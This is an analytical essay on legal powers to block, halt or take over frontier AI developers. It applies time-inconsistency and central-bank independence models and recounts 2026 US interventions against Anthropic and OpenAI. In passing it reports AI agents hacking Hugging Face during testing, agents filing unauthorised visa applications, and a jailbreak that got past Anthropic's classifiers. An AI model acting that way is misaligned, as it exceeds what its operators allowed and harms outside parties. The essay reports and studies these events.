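# Giving an Independent Authority the Power to Step In at AI Developers

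## Why a promise to step in at an AI developer may not be believed

A step-in authority is a legal power to block, supervise, direct or take control of a company once a stated condition, called the trigger, is met. Bank regulators have had such powers for generations. Some lawmakers in Washington now want to create similar powers over frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

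Interest in the idea grew quickly in 2026. In the summer, AI agents from OpenAI (systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. The number of bills grew, but Congress has passed none of those described below. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what form their AI effort would take.

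Even with a legal power to step in, a government may not use it as promised. It may say it will take tighter control of a developer whose systems become too dangerous, then find reasons to wait when that happens. It may also promise to leave careful developers alone and step in anyway. Developers plan around what they expect to happen, so a promise they don't believe will do little to change their behavior.

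One remedy is delegation, in which legislators move the decision from elected officials to another body and insulate that body from political pressure with fixed terms, limits on dismissal or its own funding. No such body exists for AI, so the evidence has to come from central banks, the US deposit insurer and the rules for closing weak banks, the takeover of the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and what US officials improvised in June 2026. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, an episode mentioned in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*.

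### The ladder of escalation

Public debate tends to go straight to nationalization, a word that can obscure as much as it clarifies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. State control has levels, and moving to a more intrusive level is an escalation. Most of what lawmakers have proposed falls into five levels.

Inspection lets officials see a company's models and records but leaves every decision with the company. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a broad form of inspection in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train to give the Department of Energy, on request, their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), according to Biometric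 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

A stronger step is to block a release, so that the company may train a model and use it in-house but may not offer it to customers. The same bill would block releases by any covered developer that failed to comply with the department's testing programme.

Halting training means intervening inside the company. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The power over internal use matters because the Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted. A power over releases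 alone would not have covered it.

Directing operations means that officials tell a company how to run a system, which may stay in service. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, drafted such steps in the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a system or cut off its users. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider a graduated scheme, from slowing a system down, to disabling one of its capabilities or reverting to an earlier version, to shutting it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a proportionate response and would then have to verify compliance, with an on-site inspection if necessary.

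Under the law on failing financial firms, the state can take control from a firm's management by appointing a conservator to keep the firm running or a receiver to wind it up. None of these bills grants either power over an AI developer. The U.S. Senate bill comes closest. It would have the Energy Department's programme draw up options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seems likely to arise.

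Stronger interventions do more harm, and part of that harm falls on the government that orders them. An inspection annoys a company, but shutting down a system that hospitals and banks rely on does damage that voters notice within hours and will blame on the government. Officials would therefore be most reluctant to carry out the threats that developers fear most.

### Why the best plan changes when the time comes

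The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) gave the standard account of how a government can sincerely plan one thing and then sensibly do another in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. Their example is a flood plain where society is better off with no houses, but where dams and levees are worth their cost once houses stand. A government that could convince everyone it would never build levees would get the best result, which is no houses and no levees. But a builder who thinks ahead would not believe such a promise, because he knows that levees will be the right decision once he and enough others have built. So people build, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

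This is time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best for its maker when announced is no longer best when the time comes to act. By the time the government decides about levees, the houses are already built, and it takes them as given. But people built them because of what they expected the government to decide. A policymaker who picks the best action at each date, given how things stand, ignores this influence of later policy on earlier choices. Kydland and Prescott showed that this method yields the best plan only if expectations of later policy do not change earlier choices or if society is indifferent to the change.

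The argument holds even if officials are competent and well-meaning. Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agrees on the goal and that policymakers know the effects of their actions. They also ruled out short-sightedness as the cause, since their policymaker considers the whole future. The problem arises because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how tomorrow's policy affects today's decisions. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2004) treats this point as the key insight of Kydland and Prescott's article, whose best-known application is to inflation.

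A rule meant to remove discretion is harder to apply to AI developers than to a flood plain, where it can simply forbid houses. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that order the same conduct in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") from rules that set out in advance a different response to each circumstance. A step-in authority with a trigger follows the second kind of rule, so someone must decide whether the trigger has been met. A house on a flood plain is easy to see, but whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, and whoever makes that judgment regains the discretion. By then, customers and whole industries may also depend on the model, just as houses may already have been built on the flood plain.

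### The threat and the assurance

When a government promises to step in at an AI developer under a trigger condition, it threatens to act if the condition holds and assures developers that it will not act otherwise. Developers may doubt the threat or the assurance.

Kydland and Prescott's paper describes a threat that a government fails to carry out and an assurance that it would be tempted to break. The government says it will not help people who build on a flood plain, and then helps them. With patents, the prospect of protection encourages research before an invention exists, but once it exists, the efficient course is to let everybody use it. A government that decided case by case would always withdraw the protection, and inventors who expected this would invest less. Kydland and Prescott remark that few people would seriously consider running a patent system this way. The usual question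 is how long a patent should last, and the law sets the length in advance.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses assurance in another setting, namely how the United States might convince rival states that it would not exploit an overwhelming lead in AI. It defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something, which is credible if the adversary believes it. The paper separates costly signals, which reveal intentions or change how much a state would lose by breaking its promise, from "foreclosure guarantees", which make the tempting option difficult or impossible to take. A developer unsure what its own government will do is in a similar position to those rival states, though it can go to court.

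In 2026 American developers had reason to doubt both the threat that the government would step in and the assurance that acceptable conduct would prevent it. President Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", while House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, WLRN reported. A developer who heard this would have little reason to expect a prompt order to halt training. Yet in August Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for federal legislation and backs the Kill Switch bill, so it has a stake in the debate. If it is right about the criteria, though, no developer could know what conduct would avoid a block.

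The FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Trahan's office summarized it in July, is meant to supply both the threat, through the Commerce Secretary's emergency order, and the assurance, through limits on that order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The Secretary must state the conditions for lifting an order and must lift it once the developer meets them. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, which resembles a foreclosure guarantee because it rules out improvised interventions.

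Developers may want a credible threat against themselves. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) offers a possible answer in a formal model of parties who invest in the same technology. In the model, regulation can leave the parties worse off, but under some rules they all prefer it to no regulation because it enforces an agreement that none of them could otherwise trust the others to keep. They would pay for such regulation, up to the amount they jointly gain. The model gives no reason to think that a legislature would find these rules.

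### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and only their relative size matters.

A developer can be careful or it can race, meaning it skips precautions to release sooner. Racing leads to harm unless the government steps in. Stepping in costs 10 and averts harm that society counts as 15, so society would want the government to act. An official who faces an election counts the same harm as only 6, perhaps because much of it would come after the vote, while the cost of stepping in comes at once. The official therefore sees stepping in as a net loss of 4 and does not act.

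The developer gains 4 by racing if the government leaves it alone, loses 8 if the government stops it, and gets 0 by being careful. Let *p* be the chance that racing brings a step-in. Racing is then worth, on average,

4 × (1 − *p*) − 8 × *p* = 4 − 12*p*,

which falls to zero at *p* = 1/3. Once the developer puts the chance of a step-in at a third or more, it is careful. But it can work out the official's sums as well as anyone, so it puts the chance near zero and races.

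The official suffers a harm that counts as 6. Had the developer believed the threat, the official would have suffered no harm and would not have needed to step in. So the official, whose values have not changed, wants to make the threat beforehand but does not want to carry it out afterwards.

If the decision instead belongs to an agency that values the harm at 15, stepping in yields 15 − 10 = 5, so the agency acts whenever the developer races. The developer expects this and is careful, so the agency rarely has to use its power. This makes real agencies hard to judge by their record, because an agency may never step in either because developers believe it would or because they don't fear it.

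The same calculation can include the assurance to careful developers. Suppose the agency sometimes stops them too, with probability *a*, and that being stopped is also worth −8 to them. Being careful is now worth −8*a* instead of 0, so the developer chooses it only if *p* is at least 1/3 + (2/3)*a*. If a careful developer has an even chance of being stopped, the chance for a racing one must be at least two thirds for the developer to choose to be careful. If the agency stops both equally often, the developer will race unless the agency stops everyone. Frequent intervention on criteria that nobody can read may therefore alarm developers, but it does little to make them careful.

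Delegation also has limits. If stepping in costs 20, an agency that values the harm at 15 will not act. If it costs only 5, the official will act without any agency. Low rungs of the ladder can therefore make a promise more believable without a new institution, so long as they still avert the harm and hurt the developer enough. The official's 6 can also change. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Voters who care that much could push the official's figure above 10, but they could also push officials to act against a developer that has done nothing to set off the trigger.

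### What an override costs

The argument so far assumes that the agency's decision is final. In practice, elected officials can nearly always override it through a legal clause, by dismissing the people who made it, by passing a new law or by plain pressure. When the agency moves to stop a racing developer, an official who cancels the order avoids the 10 and suffers the 6, a gain of 4. Let *c* be what the official loses by overriding, counting lost votes, court fights and legislative effort. If *c* is below 4, the official overrides, the developer foresees it, and the agency has no effect. The agency's threat holds only if *c* exceeds 4.

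The economist Bennett McCallum had made this objection to central banks in general. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argues that if a government cannot bind itself, it cannot bind itself to a contract with its central bank either, and that such contracts "merely relocate" the motive to break promises instead of overcoming it. McCallum also doubted that a policymaker with discretion will always give in to temptation, since nothing forces one to. This second point seems weaker for AI, because a central bank sets interest rates many times and can earn a reputation for keeping its word, whereas an authority might decide only once whether to halt a frontier developer.

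Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied that political institutions create a real override cost. These institutions can slow renegotiation of the delegation, reduce the gain from it, or rule it out. They considered the European Central Bank an example of credible delegation. Its independence rests on a treaty that member states can change only together. An American AI agency's independence would rest on an ordinary statute, so the override cost *c* would probably be lower.

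In the example, a one-in-three chance of a step-in is enough to make the developer careful, so an agency that officials would overrule half the time still deters a developer that does not know *c*. But the required chance rises with the prize for racing, and would be two thirds if that prize were 16 instead of 4.

If the override cost *c* is very high, the official will not cancel even an order that does more harm than good. Suppose that an agency with a narrow safety mandate orders a halt to one widely used system, and that the halt would cost 30. Society would lose 15 on balance if the order stood. The official gains 24 by cancelling it, and will do so if *c* is below 24. An override cost between 4 and 24 therefore protects the agency in the ordinary case and still lets the official stop it in the extreme one. It is unclear whether real institutions can hit this range, since legislators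 cannot set *c* the way they set a fine.

### What to look for in the cases

The cases need to show whether delegation makes action more likely when it is due and less likely when it is not, and whether delegation survives an official who wants to undo it. In each case, the answers depend partly on what triggers action, who decides, how the decision-maker is protected from dismissal, and how a decision can be overridden.

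The trigger for stepping in can be too loose to reassure anyone or too narrow to cover the danger. The U.S. House bill allows an emergency order after a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage, but only if the incident happens outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted much of the lawmaking, began inside a test.

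That bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the decision-maker, and the FRONTIER Act names the Secretary of Commerce. The president can dismiss either secretary at will, so both bills would create a step-in authority without delegating it to anyone outside the president's control.

Protection from dismissal varies even among bodies called independent. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) described the strong protection the Federal Reserve has. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause, meaning stated misconduct and not disagreement. The bank also funds itself from interest on government securities instead of asking Congress for money. Caputo wrote that under direct presidential control, it might overstimulate the economy before every election. He also noted that American law had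 been turning against independent agencies since the Supreme Court decided *Seila Law v. CFPB*.

The way others can override an authority's decision is the easiest feature to miss, because it need not appear in any statute. Caputo gives the example of a private body with broad formal powers, the nonprofit board that OpenAI set up to hold the company to its mission. On 17 November 2023 the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back in the job and that board had been replaced.

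## The US action against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government intervened at two frontier AI developers, and the president's appointees made every decision. They had no AI agency, no AI statute and no published criteria for when to intervene. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its two newest models to all foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later the White House had OpenAI hold back its next release. Officials dropped both restrictions within weeks, after private talks. The episode is evidence against the view that politicians will always find reasons to wait, though it did little to reassure developers who wanted to know the rules.

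### From a voluntary review to an export ban

In early April Anthropic presented Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, so they could use it to repair critical software first. US officials saw it as both an opportunity and a threat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

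President Trump's first response was a voluntary executive order, signed on 2 June. It asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models and to let officials help choose the first outside users, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* (2026). He had pulled an earlier draft in May because he feared a longer review would slow the industry. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credited David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, with keeping the order voluntary and free of any licensing regime, which he thought would serve the biggest companies.

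On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

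Lutnick's letter required a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *License to Model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, reported that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed in service, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software faced interruptions. The firm's lawyers knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

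On the ladder of escalation this comes closest to blocking a release, except that the release had already happened.

### A law written for other purposes

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a license to export something. It often sends such letters to semiconductor firms about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

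According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited two provisions. One is a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, though his order covered foreigners of every nationality and named no military use. The other is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

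It is unclear whether Anthropic exported anything. Fable users send prompts over the internet and get answers back, without seeing the model's weights or code. Under American rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export". But the Commerce Department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department would probably point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay calls this argument weak because the rules exempt finished programs from the deemed-export category, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from a finished program to its source code.

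Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, was less skeptical in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), where he judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A restriction that short can end before a court rules on it. The legal doubt made no practical difference to Anthropic, because the order took effect immediately and the company complied the same night.

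### Reasons, objections and terms

The government gave its reasons mostly through unnamed officials, who told reporters that the jailbreak had alarmed them about national security. *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), by the political risk firm RANE, reported that the White House was concerned about Chinese access to the model. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks.

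Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Lutnick's letter had given no details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that if regulators held everyone to that standard, nobody could release a new frontier model, because no safeguard in use resists every jailbreak. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one working demonstration of an attack. The company ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so outsiders with the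 Amazon report could repeat the tests.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company wanted that power set out in statute, with a fair and open procedure.

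The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organizations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on both models, and customers had Fable 5 back the next day. In his letter, which Mint's *We'll begin restoring access tomorrow* reported from Reuters, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The company promised officials earlier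 access to new models, along with staff and computing power for joint testing.

None of these terms matched the condition that the official had described to Axios on 12 June, which concerned the government's own defenses. Officials may have strengthened those defenses in the meantime, but Lutnick gave other reasons.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI never received an order. The Decoder, drawing on reporting by The Information, wrote that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, pushed the company toward a phased release of GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI had shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick called its CEO, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model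 "on par" with Mythos.

On 26 June OpenAI released Sol to a small group of partners. Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", with a cap of around 20 at launch. He had praised the June executive order within hours of its signing and had expected that OpenAI might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model while OpenAI's engineers answered questions in Washington, and the public launch followed in July.

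### Could developers have predicted it?

The officials acted in three days, although officials who worry about the next election have reason to be slow. Acting probably had little downside for them. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but few could have come to depend on it by then, and the company's older models kept working. In the earlier worked example, an official who counts the harm at only 6 will still act when the downside of acting is 5. The June action is therefore weak evidence about whether the same officials would shut down a system that hospitals had relied on for a year.

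The threat seemed to change OpenAI's behavior. OpenAI accepted limits while Anthropic's models were still offline, although it had not been served with an order. Fear may not have been its only motive, since it also saw cooperation as a path to a public launch.

The assurance to careful developers was much weaker. By 11 June, developers had seen the Commerce Department scrap President Biden's export rule for AI because it "stifled American innovation", and then a voluntary executive order issued nine days earlier. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Officials raised no objection when the company announced its release plans, according to The Information's reporting. This seems to conflict with the official's claim that the administration had sought a pause, unless the request came only after Amazon's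 report, in which case it was the only warning.

A developer could still have concluded from these events that it should do what officials ask when they ask it, and OpenAI behaved as if it had. But that rule rewards obedience to whoever holds office, and it doesn't establish how dangerous a model may be before the government acts.

Anthropic also had reason to doubt that the export order was only about safety. Mint reported that the Defense Department cancelled a $200 million deal with Anthropic in January 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (in February, according to Just Security) and signed a deal with OpenAI for similar classified work. Anthropic was already in litigation with the administration over this when the export order arrived.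 The Pentagon's action was a second intervention without a published safety trigger, and it punished Anthropic for limits the company had placed on its own product.

Some observers suspected that Commerce had singled Anthropic out because of this quarrel. Public evidence neither confirms this nor rules it out. The limits on OpenAI make it less likely, though OpenAI could negotiate a partial launch while Anthropic received a legal order. According to IBTimes UK, CNBC had also reported more than a year of talks about a government stake in OpenAI. When the officials who can shut down a product are also negotiating with its developer over contracts or shares, other developers will struggle to tell whether a decision was made for safety or commercial reasons.

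### Presidential regulation

In *Presidential Regulation*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) use the title term for this way of governing, in which a president relies on his own constitutional or statutory powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly contemplate. Courts defer more to a president than to an agency, especially on foreign affairs. A president also does not have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it.

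The practice has early precedents, such as George Washington's Proclamation of Neutrality and Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Confederate ports. According to Richard Murphy's review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, *Presidential Regulation* argues that it became normal only after 2017, under presidents of both parties. Trump used emergency powers for tariffs, and Biden used the Defense Production Act to justify rules for AI. The paper attributes the growth to gridlock in Congress, theories of strong presidential power on the right and the left, and courts that have become harder on agencies while still deferring to presidents. This scrutiny of agencies pushes more decisions toward the White House, and Meyer and Sitaraman expect more to follow. Murphy suspects that the decay of Congress was the main cause.

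The June actions only partly fit Meyer and Sitaraman's account of presidential regulation. Commerce issued the order against Anthropic under a statute that Congress wrote for export control, so the order looks partly like ordinary presidential direction of an agency, which Meyer and Sitaraman treat as a separate category. The request to OpenAI had no stated legal basis, and a court would have had little to review. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still applies the term to both cases. Meyer and Sitaraman describe presidential regulation as "less transparent, less accountable, and less stable" than legislation or ordinary agency rules, and this matches what happened. Commerce wrote to Anthropic in secret, and the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June.

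### What a president can do that an agency may not

There is still a good case for leaving the decision with a president. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, three days would have mattered, and a regulator that first had to consult on a rule would have acted too late. Legislators can give an agency emergency powers too, but a president's reach across the government is harder to copy. During the spring Anthropic dealt with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, Commerce and the national security agencies, and someone has to settle disagreements among them. An independent AI regulator would also depend on the intelligence agencies for secret information, which they might be slow to share.

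Discretion also made the controls on Fable 5 easy to reverse. They lasted 18 days, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45. If the June order was a mistake, Anthropic's customers benefited considerably from its quick reversal.

A president is also more accountable to voters, who can punish him or his party but not a regulator with a long fixed term. In *Presidential Reform of the Regulatory State*, DeMuth (2020) went further, arguing that unilateral presidential action was the most promising remedy for regulation's problems because a president's political interests often differ from those of the agencies that nominally report to him. He was writing about reforming existing agencies, not about emergencies. Meyer and Sitaraman reject the idea that an elected president's act is democratic simply because voters chose him, because legislation reflects compromise among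 representatives from across the country and agency procedure lets affected people take part, whereas a president chooses whom to consult.

In June it was also hard to identify a single person answerable for the decision. OpenAI heard from two White House offices and then from the Commerce Secretary, and Gold reported that AI companies were confused about who was directing regulation. Voters were meant to judge the decision, but they had less information than the companies.

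### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

After Silicon Valley leaders complained about improvised action, the administration considered an independent regulator like the one for American stockbrokers, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. So far it has set up something less demanding.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The commitments are voluntary, though MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology, noted that Trump has called them "morally binding". A company that breaks them risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which makes the accord a weak commitment device. Only the companies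 made commitments, and the government promised nothing about when it would step in or hold back.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times listed three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside the government. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, so it may better inform the president's decisions, but he still makes them.

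The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and jailbreaks. At the first meeting, members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of incidents.

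Clayton has already used the position to give Anthropic an instruction. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said that the government "immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected bodies, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He cited no legal power for this. He also warned the industry that the Force would not tolerate late notification, before any law had set a deadline for it.

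Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress. The Force's report is due around 12 February 2027, counted from the adoption of the charter. That is several weeks after the new Democratic majorities take their seats.

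## Central banks and the control of inflation

The Super Intelligence Force leaves the decision with the president. Most governments have done the opposite in monetary policy, giving control of interest rates to a central bank that ministers may not instruct. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, found that this independence has grown considerably in almost every country since they first surveyed the subject in 1996. They cite a count showing that 35 changes to central bank laws after 2016 increased independence and 7 reduced it. Economists have probably studied this kind of delegation more closely than any other, and they have a model of it precise enough to calculate with.

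### The temptation to inflate

The model has a policymaker who dislikes inflation but would also like the economy to produce more than it does when left alone. The policymaker tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

L = ½[π² + λ(y − ȳ − k)²]

Here π is the inflation rate and y is output. The natural level of output, ȳ, is where the economy settles when inflation is as expected, and the policymaker wants output to exceed it by k. The weight λ is the importance of output relative to inflation. Deviations from the targets are squared, so the first point of inflation adds much less to the loss than the fifth. The ½ only simplifies the algebra.

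Without k, the policymaker would have no temptation. *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (Campillo and Miron, 1997) explains why a well-meaning policymaker might be tempted. Unemployment insurance, minimum wages and similar policies can make the labor market less efficient, which holds natural output below the level that is best for society.

Output depends on surprise:

y = ȳ + (π − πᵉ)

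Here πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on their wages. If prices then rise faster than that, labor becomes cheaper for firms and they hire more. If inflation turns out as expected, output stays at ȳ, however high inflation is.

People fix their expectations first. The policymaker moves afterwards and takes πᵉ as given, just as the army's engineers took the houses on the flood plain as given. Putting the second equation into the first gives a loss of ½[π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²]. It is smallest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

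π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, so π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ)

Take λ = 0.5 and k = 4, in percentage points. Suppose the government has promised zero inflation and everyone believes it, so that πᵉ = 0. The policymaker's best choice is then 0.5 × 4 / 1.5, or 1.33, instead of the promised zero. Wage setters who can do this sum will expect 1.33. But if they expect 1.33, the best choice becomes 1.78, and if they expect that, it becomes 1.93. The climb ends only where expected and actual inflation agree. Setting πᵉ equal to π in the formula gives

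π = λk = 2

| Situation | Inflation | Output above natural level | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People believe the promise and the policymaker keeps it | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| People believe the promise and the policymaker breaks it | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| People expect the policymaker to break it | 2 | 0 | 6 |

If people trust a promise of low inflation, the policymaker gains by breaking it. Once people expect the promise to be broken, society gets 2% inflation and no extra output. Economists call the excess inflation, λk, the inflation bias. The policymaker in this model has exactly society's preferences and faces no election, so insulation from politics would not by itself lower inflation. An independent banker with the same λ of 0.5 would also produce 2% inflation.

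### The conservative central banker

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can do better by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on inflation by society's own standards. A banker with a λ of 0.1 produces inflation of 0.1 × 4, or 0.4. Measured by society's λ of 0.5, the loss is 4.08, close to the 4 that a kept promise would bring. The banker needs no rule or contract because he is doing what he prefers. Independence matters because it stops politicians from overruling him.

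Rogoff also identified a drawback of appointing a conservative banker. A shock such as a jump in the oil price can hit the economy after people have agreed wages. Output is then ȳ + (π − πᵉ) + ε, where ε is the shock, which averages zero. Solving as before, we find that the policymaker lets inflation absorb the fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the shock, and output absorbs the rest. If ε is −3, a banker with society's λ of 0.5 lets inflation rise by 1 point and output fall by 2. The conservative banker lets inflation rise by only 0.27, so output falls by 2.73, a larger loss of output and jobs than society would choose.

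The trade is worth making if shocks are small enough relative to k. With k = 4, the conservative banker serves society better unless the standard deviation of shocks exceeds about 6.6 points of output, which would be enormous. With k = 1, the limit falls to 1.65 points, so a conservative banker adds little when the temptation is small.

Rogoff found that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. Replacing a banker who shares society's λ with a slightly tougher one clearly reduces the inflation bias but barely reduces stability, because small departures from a best response have little effect. A banker who cares only about inflation has no bias, and giving him a little flexibility adds a lot of stability and almost no bias. The best λ therefore lies between these two cases, at about 0.08 when k = 4 and a typical shock is 2 points.

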